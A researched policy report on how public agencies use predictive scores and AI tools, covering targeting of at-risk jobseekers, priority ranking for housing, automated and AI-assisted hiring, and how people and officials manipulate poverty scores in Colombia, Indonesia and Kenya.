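Individual scores would matter more if the state could tutor only 45 pupils. With perfectly accurate scores, it would reach all 45 future dropouts, but if it chose 45 pupils at random from the first school, it would reach only about 18. The case for doing without individual scores is therefore strongest when risk is concentrated in a few schools and the state can help everyone in them.

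Identifying pupils at risk also does no good unless the school has something effective to offer them. Liu and colleagues contrast Wisconsin with Georgia State University, where a six-year randomised trial found that a data-guided advising programme raised the graduation rate by 7 percentage points.

### Better predictions or more places?

An agency with extra money could improve its prediction model or help more people. In *The Value of Prediction in Identifying the Worst-Off*, Fischer-Abaigar, Kern and Perdomo (2025) compare these options by the share of the worst-off people the agency reaches. They tested the comparison on records of 274,515 German jobseekers, using a model that predicted how long each person would stay unemployed.

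The model had an R² of 0.15, meaning that it explained 15% of the variation in how long people were unemployed. About 15% of spells of unemployment lasted more than a year, which is the German definition of long-term unemployment. For every 1,000 jobseekers, the results work out roughly as follows:

| Jobseekers the office sees | Long-term cases it reaches, out of 150 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 42 | 28% |
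| 250 | 84 | 56% |
| 400 | 112 | 75% |

If the office picked 100 people at random, it would reach only about 15 of the 150, so even this weak model is useful. But the office has to see 400 people to reach three-quarters of the 150, whereas with perfect predictions it could reach all of them by seeing 150 people.

Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues express the choice as a prediction-access ratio, which divides the benefit of a small increase in capacity by the benefit of an equal increase in R². Suppose seeing another 10% of jobseekers would reach 18% more of the long-term cases, while raising R² by 0.1 would reach 9% more. The ratio is 2, so the office should expand capacity unless that costs more than twice as much as improving the model.

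In a simplified model with normally distributed outcomes and errors, they prove that better prediction has its greatest effect when the agency can predict almost nothing, or when its predictions are nearly perfect and it has just enough places for everyone in the target group. Between these extremes, adding places usually brings a larger benefit than improving prediction. This holds, for example, when R² is between 0.15 and 0.85, the target group makes up between 3% and 50% of the population, and the agency has no more places than there are people in that group. The German data broadly fitted the same pattern.

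A much simpler model, a decision tree four questions deep that fits on a sheet of paper, reached between 1% and 8% fewer of the worst-off people than the complex model. An office could make up the difference by seeing a few more people, and its caseworkers could understand how the tree works.

Despite these results, adding capacity may not always be better value than improving the model. Seeing another 10% of jobseekers means paying more caseworkers every year, while an agency might pay for much of a new model only once. The measure also leaves out the harm of picking the wrong people. That is reasonable for an offer of support, less so for a compulsory course, and wrong for a fraud investigation. It also doesn't measure whether the help works, so an office could reach every jobseeker with an 80% risk and still prevent very few cases.

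Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues (2026) allow for a wider range of design choices, such as the number of places, the amount of data and the size of a payment. They calculate a "welfare surface", which shows how much good the best available targeting would do under each combination of these choices. At the best combination for a given budget, an extra euro does equal good whichever of them the agency spends it on, because otherwise the agency could do more good by moving money from one to another.

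Researchers studying German jobseekers sorted the available information into five groups and added one group at a time. Most of the improvement came from people's past dealings with the employment agency. A simple rule based on that history captured nearly all the useful information, so paying to link further records would have brought little benefit. The researchers had no real figures for the cost of adding data, but under the costs they assumed, an office should first obtain the most informative records and then spend its money on seeing more people.

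They also simulated a cash programme in Ethiopia, using a 2015 survey of 4,694 households. The programme pays $100 to households that look poor on a short questionnaire, which costs $13 per household. A typical programme of this kind has questionnaire data on 20% of households and pays 5% of them. If the aim is to reach as many households below the poverty line as possible, this is about the right balance, and both figures should rise as the budget grows.

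The answer changes if payments to poorer households count for more. Under the study's formula, a small payment to one household is worth about eight times as much as the same payment to a household with twice the consumption. Telling the very poor from the slightly less poor then matters more, so the programme should spend much of its first money on questionnaires. The same data and costs therefore support different policies, depending on how officials define success.

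### What strict ranking does when places run short

In most of these studies, places go to the people at the top of the list until no places are left. An agency could instead reserve a share of the places for each category of applicant. Moon and Guha (2026), in *The Paradox of Prioritization in Public Sector Algorithms*, compare the two methods and find that strict ranking can produce much larger relative differences between groups when resources are scarce.

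Suppose 200 people apply for housing, 100 from group A and 100 from group B. Officials give high priority to 80 people from A and 20 from B, and low priority to everyone else. Under strict ranking, high-priority applicants get every place until all of them have homes. Under weighted shares, high-priority applicants get 70% of the places and low-priority applicants get 30%. Within each priority level, everyone has an equal chance.

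| Places | Strict ranking: A and B housed | A's chance relative to B's | Weighted shares: A and B housed | A's chance relative to B's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 140 | 88% and 52% | 1.7 times | 87% and 53% | 1.6 times |
| 100 | 80% and 20% | 4 times | 62% and 38% | 1.6 times |
| 10 | 8% and 2% | 4 times | 6.2% and 3.8% | 1.6 times |

With 140 places, the methods give almost the same result. Under strict ranking, members of A are 1.7 times as likely as members of B to get a home, and this rises to four times as places become scarcer. Under weighted shares, the ratio stays at 1.6. With only 10 places, the gap under strict ranking is 6 percentage points, which an official may consider small, but an applicant from B is more likely to notice that people from A have four times the chance.

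Moon and Guha apply the methods to shelter data from a large North American city, in an imagined scheme that favours families over single adults. If only 5% of people in shelters can get permanent housing, strict ranking houses 5.5% of refugees and 4.4% of others. Refugees have a 26% higher chance of housing because they are more likely to be in families. With 70% of places for families and 30% for single adults, the difference falls to 13%. Moon and Guha chose the 70/30 split arbitrarily, so the 13% only illustrates the effect.

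A smaller gap between groups isn't necessarily fairer. In the invented example with 10 places, weighted shares give 3 homes to low-priority applicants while 93 high-priority applicants get none. Strict ranking is easier to defend if the categories reflect need accurately. When scores are as weak as those for German jobseekers, people just above and below the threshold may hardly differ, which makes strict ranking harder to defend.

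Moon and Guha note that lotteries are arguably a fairer procedure, but may be unacceptable when some people need help much more than others. An agency could reduce that problem by holding a lottery only among people with similar scores. It could then compare the winners with the losers to learn who gains from the help, which a risk score doesn't show.

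## What do automated hiring systems select for?

An employment office can eventually learn which jobseekers found work, but an employer never learns how the applicants it rejected would have done the job, and may find it hard to measure how well its own staff do theirs. Most civil services promise to appoint on merit. The Merit Protection Commissioner's *Annual Report 2021–22* (2022) explains that Australian law requires an agency to compare candidates' capacity to achieve what the job requires. The agency has to predict that capacity, because the candidates haven't done the work yet and there is no record of it. Merit is also relative, because the best candidate in a weak field might come tenth in a strong one.

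### The labels that stand in for merit

An employer that wants to train a hiring model usually chooses among these labels:

| Label | Who has one | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Past hiring decisions | Everyone who applied | Whether the recruiters chose well |
| Supervisor ratings | People the employer hired | Work the supervisor doesn't see or doesn't value |
| Retention | People the employer hired | How well they work while they stay |
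| Test scores | Everyone who took the test | Anything the test doesn't cover, such as patience with a distressed claimant |

Past hiring decisions supply the most training data, but even a model that predicts them perfectly only reproduces recruiters' choices, including their mistakes. In the best-known example, Amazon engineers began building a model in 2014 to rate applicants, using résumés the company had received over ten years, mostly from men. Reuters reported in 2018 that the model had marked down résumés containing the word "women's". Amazon corrected for that word, but could not be sure the model wouldn't discriminate in other ways, and dropped the project.

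Ratings and retention are measured on the job, but they exist only for applicants who were hired, a problem known as selective labels. Selecting for retention can even favour worse workers. Suppose an office hires 100 clerks, half of them excellent and half mediocre. Within a year, 20 of the excellent clerks leave for better jobs, while 10 of the mediocre ones leave. A model trained to predict who stays will give people like the mediocre clerks a score of 80% and people like the excellent ones 60%.

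An employer can collect test scores from every applicant before anyone starts work. But to find out whether the test is relevant to the job, the employer has to compare the scores with ratings or retention, so it still faces the problems with those labels.

### Services Australia's promotions

Services Australia, the agency that pays most of the country's federal benefits, employs more than 34,000 people and often fills many posts at once. In December 2020 it advertised jobs at two grades and received about 18,000 applications. A panel of staff would normally screen and interview the candidates. To save staff time and hire faster, the agency instead outsourced the selection to a recruitment firm, which ran it entirely online and without a panel.

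Candidates took psychometric tests, filled in questionnaires and recorded video answers to set questions. Some of the assessment was automated or AI-assisted. Candidates had to reach a benchmark at each step to go on to the next, and their rating on the last step determined whether they entered a "merit pool" for either grade. From August 2021, the agency promoted 747 existing public servants from these pools.

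A public servant who misses out on a promotion at these grades can ask the Merit Protection Commissioner, an independent official, for a review. A committee of three then compares the promoted person with whoever asked for the review. It reads the applications and referee reports and can interview people again. Committees reviewed 115 of the Services Australia promotions and overturned 11 of them, or 9.6%. They reviewed 154 promotions from all other recruitment that year and overturned one, or about 0.6%, almost the same rate as the year before.

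The 9.6% can't be applied to all 747 promotions, because the 115 were not a random sample. Disappointed candidates may have challenged the most doubtful decisions, which would make the rate too high. But outside applicants had no right to a review, and a promotion stood unless someone better than the promoted person had asked for one, both of which would lower it.

Another weakness of the comparison with other recruitment is that ordinary selection panels rely on much the same evidence as the review committees. The two may agree because they look at the same things rather than because both are right. Testing whether the committees chose better people than the online process would mean following those people at work and again choosing a label for good performance.

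The Commissioner, then Linda Waugh, concluded that the process did not always select the most meritorious candidates, but did not say which technique had failed. The series of benchmarks could have been part of the cause. If a strong candidate has a 90% chance of passing each of four unrelated steps, she has only a 66% chance of passing them all. An outstanding result on one step also can't make up for narrowly failing another.

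The merit pools may also have contributed. The rules treat everyone in a pool as equally suitable, so the agency could promote any of them, but a review committee had to decide which of two people was better. A test that can separate plausible candidates from hopeless ones may be useless for making that decision.

The tests were most likely a poor proxy for merit from the start, or the agency combined them badly. Nothing suggests that candidates gamed them. Services Australia reviewed the process and changed it for later rounds. Across the public service, committees overturned 11 of 355 promotions (3%) in 2024–25, according to the Australian Public Service Commission's *Merit in the APS*. The government has since changed the review scheme as well. The Commission explains that the old scheme predated the common use of large pools and did not let committees consider whether the selection process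 itself was flawed.

Other agencies had trouble with similar tools. The Merit Protection Commissioner's *Guidance material for using AI-assisted recruitment tools* reports that 15 of 66 agencies surveyed in 2022 said they had used automated or AI-assisted recruitment in the past year. The benefit they mentioned most often was saving time. Most agencies that had stopped using such tools said the tools did not work as intended. The guidance warns that much of the readily available research on these products comes from the companies that sell them. It advises agencies not to reject people based on a single AI assessment, and to run a new tool alongside the old method before relying on it.

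### American applicants who rated themselves

After a hiring reform in 2010, US federal agencies relied heavily on applicants' assessments of themselves, according to *Chance to Compete Act of 2024*, a plan by the Office of Personnel Management for replacing this method. A questionnaire lists the tasks in a job, and applicants rate their experience of each, up to "expert". The personnel office turns the answers into a score and sends the manager a list of the people who scored best.

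Applicants have an obvious incentive to overrate themselves. They "tend to self-rate that they're an expert on everything", Jenny Mattingley of the Partnership for Public Service, a non-profit, told Federal News Network (*More federal hiring reforms to come*). Managers then receive lists of people who say they are qualified but have not shown that they can do the work. An applicant can also copy the advertisement's wording into a résumé, and a personnel officer who isn't a specialist in the job may take the matching words as proof that the applicant is qualified.

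Suppose 200 people apply for a job as a database engineer and 20 of them are experts. Of the 180 others, 80% give themselves top marks for everything. The experts are more aware of what they don't know, so only 75% of them give themselves top marks. That leaves 159 people with a perfect score, of whom 15 are experts. If the personnel office sends the manager ten of these names at random, the list will contain no experts about 36% of the time, and the manager may well hire nobody and start again. Drawing ten names from all 200 applicants would have been slightly better, because 10% of them are experts, compared with 9.4% of those with a perfect score.

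In *Beyond the checkbox*, written for the Niskanen Center think tank, Madison and Menchaca (2025) also argue that most federal hiring rests on self-assessments that do little to distinguish between candidates. The questionnaire is largely a proxy that stopped working because applicants had a reason to inflate their answers. Anonymous answers from people with nothing to gain might be fairly informative, although some people would still misjudge themselves. When a job depends on the answers, honest applicants are at a disadvantage.

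Some agencies had moved away from the questionnaires before Congress acted. According to FEDweek, the share of job announcements that used some other assessment ranged from 72% at the General Services Administration, which manages federal buildings and purchasing, to 11% at the Department of Homeland Security and 10% at the Department of Justice.

The Chance to Compete Act became law in December 2024. For its first three years, agencies are to give preference to technical assessments, which test the skills the job needs (GovInfo, *Chance to Compete Act of 2024*). A technical assessment might be a work sample or an interview with a specialist in the field. The Trump administration built on the law in its Merit Hiring Plan of May 2025, and an executive order that October gave agencies further instructions for carrying it out (Congressional Research Service, *Federal Hiring Process for Positions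 in the Competitive Civil Service*).

OPM's *Guidance on the use of self-reported assessments* now allows agencies to use self-assessments only in limited circumstances, and the limits also apply to internal promotions. OPM is replacing the questionnaires occupation by occupation and aims to finish in the 2028 financial year. Its *Chance to Compete Act of 2024 Consolidated Report to Congress* says that many agencies have made measurable progress but still need sustained investment to develop and validate alternatives. Good tests take specialists' time for every kind of job, while agencies can reuse a questionnaire at almost no cost.

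### When AI writes the application

A tailored cover letter used to be harder to fake than a tick in a box, because it took effort. Economists call this a costly signal, and it works if sending it takes more effort for weaker candidates. Suppose a tailored letter raises a freelancer's chance of winning a $100 job by five percentage points, which is worth $5. An able programmer understands the job quickly and can write the letter in time worth $3, while a weaker one would need time worth $8 and so doesn't write one. The employer can tell them apart by their letters, even if the job involves no writing. Once software writes the letter for free, both send one and the employer can no longer use it to tell them apart.

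Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, looked for this effect on Freelancer.com, where people bid for short jobs. Their data covered 2.7 million applications for about 61,000 coding jobs posted between January 2021 and July 2024. A language model rated each application on nine criteria, such as whether the applicant had read the job details and understood the job's goal.

Before ChatGPT was released in November 2022, making an application one standard deviation more tailored improved a worker's chances of being hired as much as cutting their price by $26. Employers had good reason to value tailoring, since workers who put in more effort were more likely to finish the job. After the release, employers' willingness to pay for tailoring fell sharply, and tailoring no longer predicted whether the worker they hired would finish the job. Among applications written with the website's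 own AI tool, the more tailored ones had taken less effort. The average number of applications per job also rose from 29 to 63.

Galdin and Silbert then built a model of the earlier market and simulated what would happen if written applications carried no information. In the simulation, employers hired workers in the top fifth of ability 19% less often and those in the bottom fifth 14% more often. This is close to a worst case, because the simulated employers had no new interview or test to replace the letters. The researchers also inferred ability from workers' prices and the effort they put into applying, rather than measuring it directly.

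A second study of the same website, *Signaling in the Age of AI* (Cui, Dias and Ye, 2025), shows how real employers adapted. In April 2023, the website launched an AI writing tool that only workers on certain paid plans could use. The study compared workers with and without access, in data covering 5.8 million applications. Access made letters more tailored, and the workers who had previously written the least tailored letters gained most.

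After the tool launched, the correlation between tailoring a letter and getting a reply from the employer fell by 52%. It fell even for letters written without the tool, because employers couldn't tell which letters had been written with it. Employers relied more on workers' past records on the website, and the correlation between those records and replies rose by 22%. The researchers found no change in overall hiring, wages or job completion over the five months after the launch.

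These results are consistent with the simulation, because the real employers still had other information and AI had not written every letter. But the shift to past records favours established workers over newcomers, even though Galdin and Silbert estimate that characteristics such as reputation explain only about 3% of the variation in ability.

Employers relied on cover letters for years, and the letters remained useful until it became easy to imitate a good one. A change in technology can therefore make a proxy useless even if an agency gives it no more weight than before.

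### When AI reads it too

An employer whose applications double may use a language model to sort them. Xu, Li and Jiang (2025), in *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, tested whether such models favour their own writing. They took 2,245 résumés that people had written before language models were common, removed the opening summary from each and had a model write a new one from the rest of the résumé. They then had the same model pick the stronger of the two summaries. Both described the same person, so differences in qualifications couldn't explain the choice.

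After statistical controls for writing quality, the larger models were 67 to 82 percentage points more likely to pick their own summaries than the human-written ones. GPT-4o had the 82-point gap, which means it picked its own version about 91% of the time and the human's about 9%. Three of the models often chose their own version even when human readers thought the person's summary was better.

Models preferred their own text less consistently when the alternative came from another model. GPT-4o, for example, preferred DeepSeek-V3's summaries to its own. Models may therefore be favouring a polished style that several of them share, rather than recognising their own work. Either tendency would put applicants who write without AI at a disadvantage.

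Xu and colleagues also simulated shortlisting in 24 occupations. In each run, four candidates were chosen for interview from ten résumés, five written by humans and five counterparts with AI summaries. Candidates who had used the same model as the employer were 23% to 60% more likely to be shortlisted than those with human-written résumés, with the largest gaps in fields such as sales and accounting.

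Real applicants differ in their qualifications as well as their prose, so style would probably matter less in practice. The experiment used models from 2024 and earlier, and newer ones may behave differently. Telling the model to ignore who had written the text reduced the gap from 82 points to 61 for GPT-4o, and from 79 to 30 for Llama 3.3. Combining the large model's vote with those of two small models that had little bias reduced the gap to between 23 and 30 points for all three large models tested.

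A screening model with this bias is a bad proxy from the start, because it rewards a style of writing that has little to do with the job. Once applicants learn which model an employer uses, they will have an incentive to write in the style it favours, and the advantage of doing so will grow if many employers use the same model.

### Interviews led by AI

The best evidence for automation comes from job interviews. For *Voice AI in Firms*, Jabarian and Henkel (2025) worked with a recruitment company that received about 70,000 applications for customer service jobs in the Philippines. They randomly assigned applicants to be interviewed by a human recruiter, to be interviewed by an AI over the phone, or to choose between the two. The AI followed the same interview guide as the recruiters. Applicants then took a language and reasoning test, and a human recruiter made every hiring decision.

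Applicants assigned to the AI interviewer were 12% more likely to receive an offer than those assigned to a person (9.73% compared with 8.70%). They were also 18% more likely to start work and 17% more likely to work there for at least a month. The company's recruiters had expected the AI to do worse. Given a choice, 78% of applicants picked the AI. Of those it interviewed, 3.3% reported gender discrimination, compared with 6% of those interviewed by a person.

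More offers don't prove better selection. The company made an offer to anyone who was good enough, rather than to a fixed number of people, so recruiters could have made more offers by lowering their standards. The extra hires should then have done worse. But among applicants who accepted an offer, those from the AI interviews were 6% more likely to start and 6% more likely to remain after a month. In a revised version of the study, Jabarian and Henkel (2026) add that the people hired were no less productive.

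They attribute the improvement to more consistent interviews, which covered more of the required topics and drew out more relevant information. In terms of Goodhart's law, the AI reduced the random error in the proxy. The higher interview scores may also have another cause. Recruiters had conducted the human interviews they marked but not the AI's, and people may judge a conversation differently when they took part in it.

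In 5% of the AI's interviews, the applicant ended the conversation because they didn't want to talk to an AI, and 7% had technical problems. After the study, Jabarian took an unpaid advisory post at the recruitment company, which had no role in the analysis.

Recorded interviews, in which applicants answer set questions with nobody on the other end, put off far more people than live ones do. Avery, Ip and colleagues (2026), in *A Brave New World of Hiring*, randomly assigned more than 3,000 applicants for American technology jobs to different kinds of interview. About 85% continued with their application when there was no interview, compared with about 68% when there was a live online interview and 40% when there was a recorded one. Well-qualified applicants were among those who dropped out, and women were five percentage points less likely than men to complete a recorded interview.

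Services Australia had also asked for recorded video answers. If good candidates gave up at that stage, the agency would never have assessed them, and the reviews of its promotions would mostly have missed the loss. Other AI interviews can have the same problem. In one experiment in *Better Together* (2025), employers invited 4,323 applicants for real jobs to an AI interview that took 30 to 40 minutes, and only 1,108 completed it. Those who did may have been the keenest, so an employer who selects from them may partly be selecting for free time and persistence.

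Avery and colleagues also compared a commercial AI tool with professional recruiters on the same 1,019 recorded interviews. The tool's scores predicted whether applicants had a job a year later, and how senior it was, at least twice as well as the recruiters' scores did. The share of women on its shortlists was also over ten percentage points higher. The recruiters' scores varied with the time of day, and a good or bad first answer affected their marks for the rest.

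This is strong evidence against assuming that a human interviewer is the safer choice, but the label, having a job a year later, shows only that another employer hired the applicant and not whether they do the job well. Most of the largest American companies use the same tool, so some applicants may have got their later jobs partly because the tool scored them highly again.

### Trying unfamiliar candidates

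A hiring model trained on past choices also gives low scores to kinds of applicants the employer has rarely hired, so the employer never collects the evidence that would correct those scores. Better interviews don't solve this problem. *Hiring as Exploration* (Li, Raymond and Bergman, 2020) proposes a model that adds a bonus for uncertainty, ranking applicants by how good they might plausibly turn out to be rather than by its single best guess.

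Suppose a firm has interviewed 400 applicants from familiar universities and hired 80 of them, a rate of 20%. It has interviewed 10 from a little-known college and hired one, a rate of 10%. An ordinary model will always prefer the familiar universities. But the college's rate is based on only ten interviews, so its margin of error (two standard errors) is 19 points, compared with 4 for the universities. If the firm adds these margins to its estimates, it gets 24% for the universities and 29% for the college, so it interviews more people from the college.

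If the firm interviews another 90 applicants from the college and still hires only 10% of the total, the margin shrinks to 6 points. The college's score falls to 16%, and the firm goes back to its usual universities. If a third of the 90 are good enough to hire, the firm has used 90 interviews to find talent that the ordinary model would have kept missing.

Li and colleagues tested the method on data from one Fortune 500 company's recruitment for professional jobs. The data covered nearly 90,000 applications over 40 months, according to MIT Sloan. The exploring model chose a more diverse group than the company's recruiters did, and the people it chose had a better chance of being hired after an interview. Ordinary models also improved the hiring rate but selected far fewer Black and Hispanic applicants.

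The company had rejected about 95% of applicants on their résumés alone, so the researchers had to estimate how most applicants would have fared. They also measured quality by whether the company went on to hire the person. Exploration can correct a model trained on too few people of one kind, but if the company's interviewers undervalue those people, the model will learn to undervalue them too.

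### From private firms to public appointments

Apart from the Australian promotions and the American questionnaires, all this evidence comes from private employers or from freelancers' customers. Written applications should become weaker evidence of ability in government too, because AI makes writing easier for applicants to any employer. But the effect on who gets hired will probably differ in size. Part of the loss in Galdin and Silbert's simulation arises because weaker workers tend to charge less, and win jobs on price once employers can't judge quality. A civil service with fixed pay grades doesn't choose the cheapest bidder. However, it can't easily switch to online reputations, and if it relies more on experience inside government, it will shut out newcomers.

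The AI interview experiment is harder to apply to government hiring. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of research on AI recruitment, cautions that the experiment covered one provider, one labour market and one kind of job. A government call centre might see similar results because it also hires many people against a fixed standard. Promotion to a policy job is different because only one person can get the job and the agency must show that nobody else was better. Staying for a month would also reveal very little about someone in a secure government career.

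A private company may explore by interviewing someone partly to learn about people like them, but in public service hiring, Australian law makes the assessment of each candidate's suitability the primary consideration. An agency could probably still explore when deciding whom to interview, as long as it made the final choice on merit. It would also have to explain to a rejected applicant why someone with a lower predicted score got an interview.

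Some evidence comes from a public employment service, although it concerns matching people to vacancies rather than appointing civil servants. *Applied and Filtered* (2026) audits the partly automated system that Barcelona's city council used to put jobseekers forward to employers. It follows about 497,000 pairings of a candidate and a vacancy through seven stages between 2017 and 2022, including choices by council staff and employers. According to *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents*, the overall figures looked equal between groups but hid disparities by age and salary. An audit of the software alone could have missed disparities caused by people's choices before or after the software ran.

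Public employers have so far published more rules about AI in applications than measurements of its effects. The Australian Public Service Commission's *Principles for candidate use of AI in recruitment* (2026) ask applicants to be truthful and to avoid anything that might misrepresent them or undermine selection on merit. The Commission's *Guide for managing candidate use of AI in recruitment* (2026) requires agencies to give applicants these principles or a link to them, which may help those who want to know what is acceptable. But Cui and colleagues point out that software for detecting AI writing is unreliable, so the rules depend on applicants' honesty, as the American questionnaires did.

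The New South Wales public service commissioner has told agencies that they should not use AI to screen candidates or make decisions about them, because of bias and invented facts, according to iTnews' *NSW gov employers 'should not' use AI for hiring decisions*. Agencies may still use it to summarise candidates' answers and interviewers' notes. A panel that reads only the summaries will judge candidates on what the summaries include, so AI can still influence who gets the job.

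## How do claimants, agencies and contractors respond to being scored?

Job applicants who tailor their writing to screening software have to guess what it rewards, but officials in Colombia learned the exact formula for a score used to decide who got subsidised health insurance. Researchers could see what changed because the records start before the officials learned the formula and continue for several years afterwards.

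### Colombia's poverty score

Many countries can't check a poor family's income, because people who work informally leave no tax record. They use a proxy-means test instead. An interviewer records details such as the roof material and the number of children, and a formula estimates from these how poor the family is.

Colombia introduced such a test in 1994. Each family received a score from 0 (poorest) to 100, and urban families who scored 47 or less qualified for subsidised health insurance. The central government supplied the questionnaire and the software, but each municipality conducted the interviews and processed the answers.

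Camacho and Conover (2010), in *Manipulation of Social Program Eligibility*, examined the records of about 18 million people in urban Colombia. Some time after July 1997, the central government explained the scoring formula to municipal officials in a presentation and a pamphlet. From 1998, many more people scored just below the eligibility cutoff of 47 than just above it, and the gap grew until 2003. A recession in 1999 made many Colombians poorer, but it would not produce a sharp break at exactly 47. Household surveys, where nobody gained from a low score, showed no such break.

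Some families cheated, and there were stories of people hiding their possessions or borrowing children for the interview. The records also point to much larger manipulation by people with access to the data. On a single day, one municipality recorded interviews with about 45,000 people from different neighbourhoods, all of whom scored 31. They had the same schooling, earnings and possessions, and their forms named the same supervisor, coordinator and data-entry worker. Across the country, Camacho and Conover found about 415,000 people with suspiciously similar answers. Of these, 97% scored below the threshold, compared with about half of those in a national survey.

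The recorded scores mostly matched the recorded answers, so the people who cheated had usually changed the answers rather than overwritten the scores. An auditor who only recalculated the scores would have found few errors.

Local politicians could win votes by helping people qualify for health insurance. The break at 47 was larger where mayoral elections were more closely contested, but only among interviews from the six months before a vote. Before officials knew the formula, they had used the cruder method of holding many more interviews ahead of elections, since many people believed that an interview was enough to qualify.

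By a rough estimate, manipulation changed the scores of three million people, equal to about a third of the number who should have qualified. Camacho and Conover acknowledge that it may have done some good if the formula had wrongly excluded people in need. But the scores had shown no consistent break at 47 before officials learned the formula, which makes this an unusually clear case of a proxy becoming less reliable when people manipulate it.

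### Indonesia's televisions

A poverty score could also do harm by discouraging families from buying useful things, such as a phone, if they might lose their benefits for owning them. Banerjee, Hanna and colleagues (2020), in *The (lack of) distortionary effects of proxy-means tests*, tested this in Indonesia, where the government interviewed 25 million households in 2015 to decide who should get help. In randomly chosen provinces, the form asked whether the household owned a flat-screen television. In the others, it asked how many rooms the home had. The researchers also randomised a question about mobile phone SIM cards.

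About six months later, in a separate national survey, households in the television provinces were 15% less likely to say they owned a flat-screen television. Shops' sales figures showed no matching fall, and the researchers estimate that at least 96% of the drop came from households under-reporting televisions rather than buying fewer. After another year the difference had disappeared. The question about SIM cards had no detectable effect on what people reported or owned.

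Indonesian families therefore seem to have hidden televisions rather than gone without them. They did so even in a survey unconnected with benefits, which matters because governments use such surveys to measure poverty.

The findings from the two countries are compatible, partly because Camacho and Conover looked at the scores themselves, while Banerjee and colleagues looked at later purchases and answers. The Indonesian experiment can't show how many people lied in the original interviews, since households in the other provinces never answered the television question in those interviews.

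The opportunities to manipulate the score also differed. Indonesia kept its formula secret and used dozens of household characteristics, so families couldn't tell how much owning a television affected their score. The formula in fact ignored televisions. A Colombian official who knew the formula could move thousands of families below the threshold by changing a few answers, without any of them giving anything up. The Indonesian result is good evidence that a secret formula with many inputs does little to distort what people buy. It doesn't show what would happen if the government published the formula or local politicians controlled the data.

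### A formula that expects people to respond

An agency that can't keep its formula secret could choose one that is harder to manipulate. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (*Manipulation-Robust Prediction*, 2025) tried this in Kenya with a smartphone app that recorded how people used their phones. Lenders there use similar data to decide how much credit to offer.

In their model, the formula adds *β* to a person's score for each extra unit of some behaviour, such as sending a text. Changing that behaviour by *d* units costs the person ½ × *c* × *d*², where *c* measures how hard it is to change. The person stops when another unit would cost more than it earns, which happens at

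*d* = *β* / *c*

If each text adds 1 shilling to a payment and *c* is 0.1, people will send 10 extra texts. If each phone call adds 1 shilling and *c* is 2, they will make half an extra call on average.

If everyone sent 10 extra texts, the agency could cancel the effect by subtracting 10 shillings from every payment. But some people can change a behaviour more easily than others. One person might send 20 extra texts and another only 2, and the agency could learn nothing about their incomes from the difference. An ordinary model is fitted to how people behaved before they had a reason to change, whereas a "strategy-robust" model is fitted to how they are expected to behave afterwards, so it gives less weight to behaviour that some people can change easily.

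To estimate how hard it was to manipulate phone use, the researchers gave participants randomly chosen weekly challenges, such as earning 3 shillings for every text they sent in the evening. Texts were easier to manipulate than calls, and outgoing messages easier than incoming ones. People who described themselves as good with technology found manipulation easier, so a formula open to manipulation would favour them.

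The researchers then offered people up to 1,000 shillings a week, about US$10, if the app guessed that they were, for example, high earners. Only some participants saw the formula. *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (2020), an earlier version of the study, reports 1,557 participants in the experiment.

Showing people the formula made the standard models perform 23% worse, but the robust ones only 9.3% worse. The robust approach therefore avoided about 59% of the performance loss from disclosure, although the margin of error is wide (roughly 22% to 96%).

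Robustness might be expected to cost some accuracy when nobody is gaming the formula. In a 2026 appendix, Björkegren and colleagues use their model to predict the typical error in payments based on guesses about income:

| | Formula secret | Formula disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | $3.57 | $3.88 |
| Robust model | $3.58 | $3.59 |
| Robust model, with costs estimated from a survey | $3.58 | $3.64 |

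The robust model loses about one cent of accuracy but saves 29 cents if the formula becomes known. The result in the last row is encouraging for agencies that can't run a long experiment, because it relies on asking people how they would respond. For guesses about intelligence, however, disclosing the formula made almost no difference to any of the models, so a robust model could save little.

A welfare agency should be cautious about these numbers. The participants were volunteers playing for small sums, and each challenge lasted a week. People whose rent depends on a score would have more reason to manipulate it and more time to learn how. The model also assumes that individuals change their own behaviour, so it would not have stopped Colombian officials from changing the records.

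### When is a response gaming?

In *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*, Cofone and Strandburg (2026) use "gaming" only for behaviour that wins people a favourable decision they don't deserve, and distinguish it from two responses that do good. An agency may mistake such responses for cheating when it sees people change their behaviour after it publishes a formula.

One response to being scored is real improvement. If a public employer's score gives points for a bookkeeping certificate, an applicant who learns bookkeeping to earn it becomes a better candidate, but gains the same number of points as an applicant who games the score by buying a worthless certificate.

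Changing a record can also correct the system's mistake. South Africa's grant check treats every deposit in an applicant's bank account as income. A woman with no income might fail the check because her brother's wages go into her account. If she asks him to use another account, she changes the record without changing her need. This looks like gaming in the data, but the new decision is correct because she was eligible all along.

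Cofone and Strandburg argue that disclosing a piece of information creates a serious risk of gaming only if four conditions hold:

- The proxy is a loose enough match for the goal to leave room for manipulation.
- The information concerns something people can change.
- Changing it is worth the trouble.
- The change improves their score without making them any more deserving.

Applicants can't change their age to get a better score, and nobody outside the agency can change the data it used to train a model. A formula with hundreds of interacting inputs may also be too complicated to manipulate, even if people can see it.

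### Should agencies keep their formulas secret?

Colombia responded to the manipulation by writing a new questionnaire and formula in 2003 and keeping the formula secret. Most governments with proxy-means tests also keep their formulas secret. But Colombia's central government had given the formula to municipal officials, who were best placed to misuse it, so the country's experience is weaker support for secrecy than it seems. The break at 47 tended to be smaller in places with more community organisations and higher newspaper sales. This is only suggestive evidence that public scrutiny discourages officials from cheating.

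Secrecy also protects agencies from embarrassment. Cofone and Strandburg describe officials as agents of the public who may have interests of their own, such as saving effort or hiding a bad design. An official who says disclosure would lead to gaming may be right, but has a reason to say so even if it would not. In Arkansas, errors in the software that set home care hours came to light only after people sued.

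Agencies also defend secrecy by claiming that a formula is a trade secret. The usual justification for trade secrets is that companies won't invest in new products if rivals can copy them. Cofone and Strandburg reply that this argument doesn't apply to a formula the government wrote itself, and is weak when the government paid a company to design one for it. The argument is stronger when an agency buys a standard product that the company also sells to others.

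Under one proposal, agencies would release different information to different people. An agency could publish its objective, the kind of data it used and its error rates for different groups, none of which helps anyone manipulate a score. It could show the riskier details to an auditor. If the errors fell mostly in one direction, or much more heavily on one group, the agency would have to disclose more or justify its refusal.

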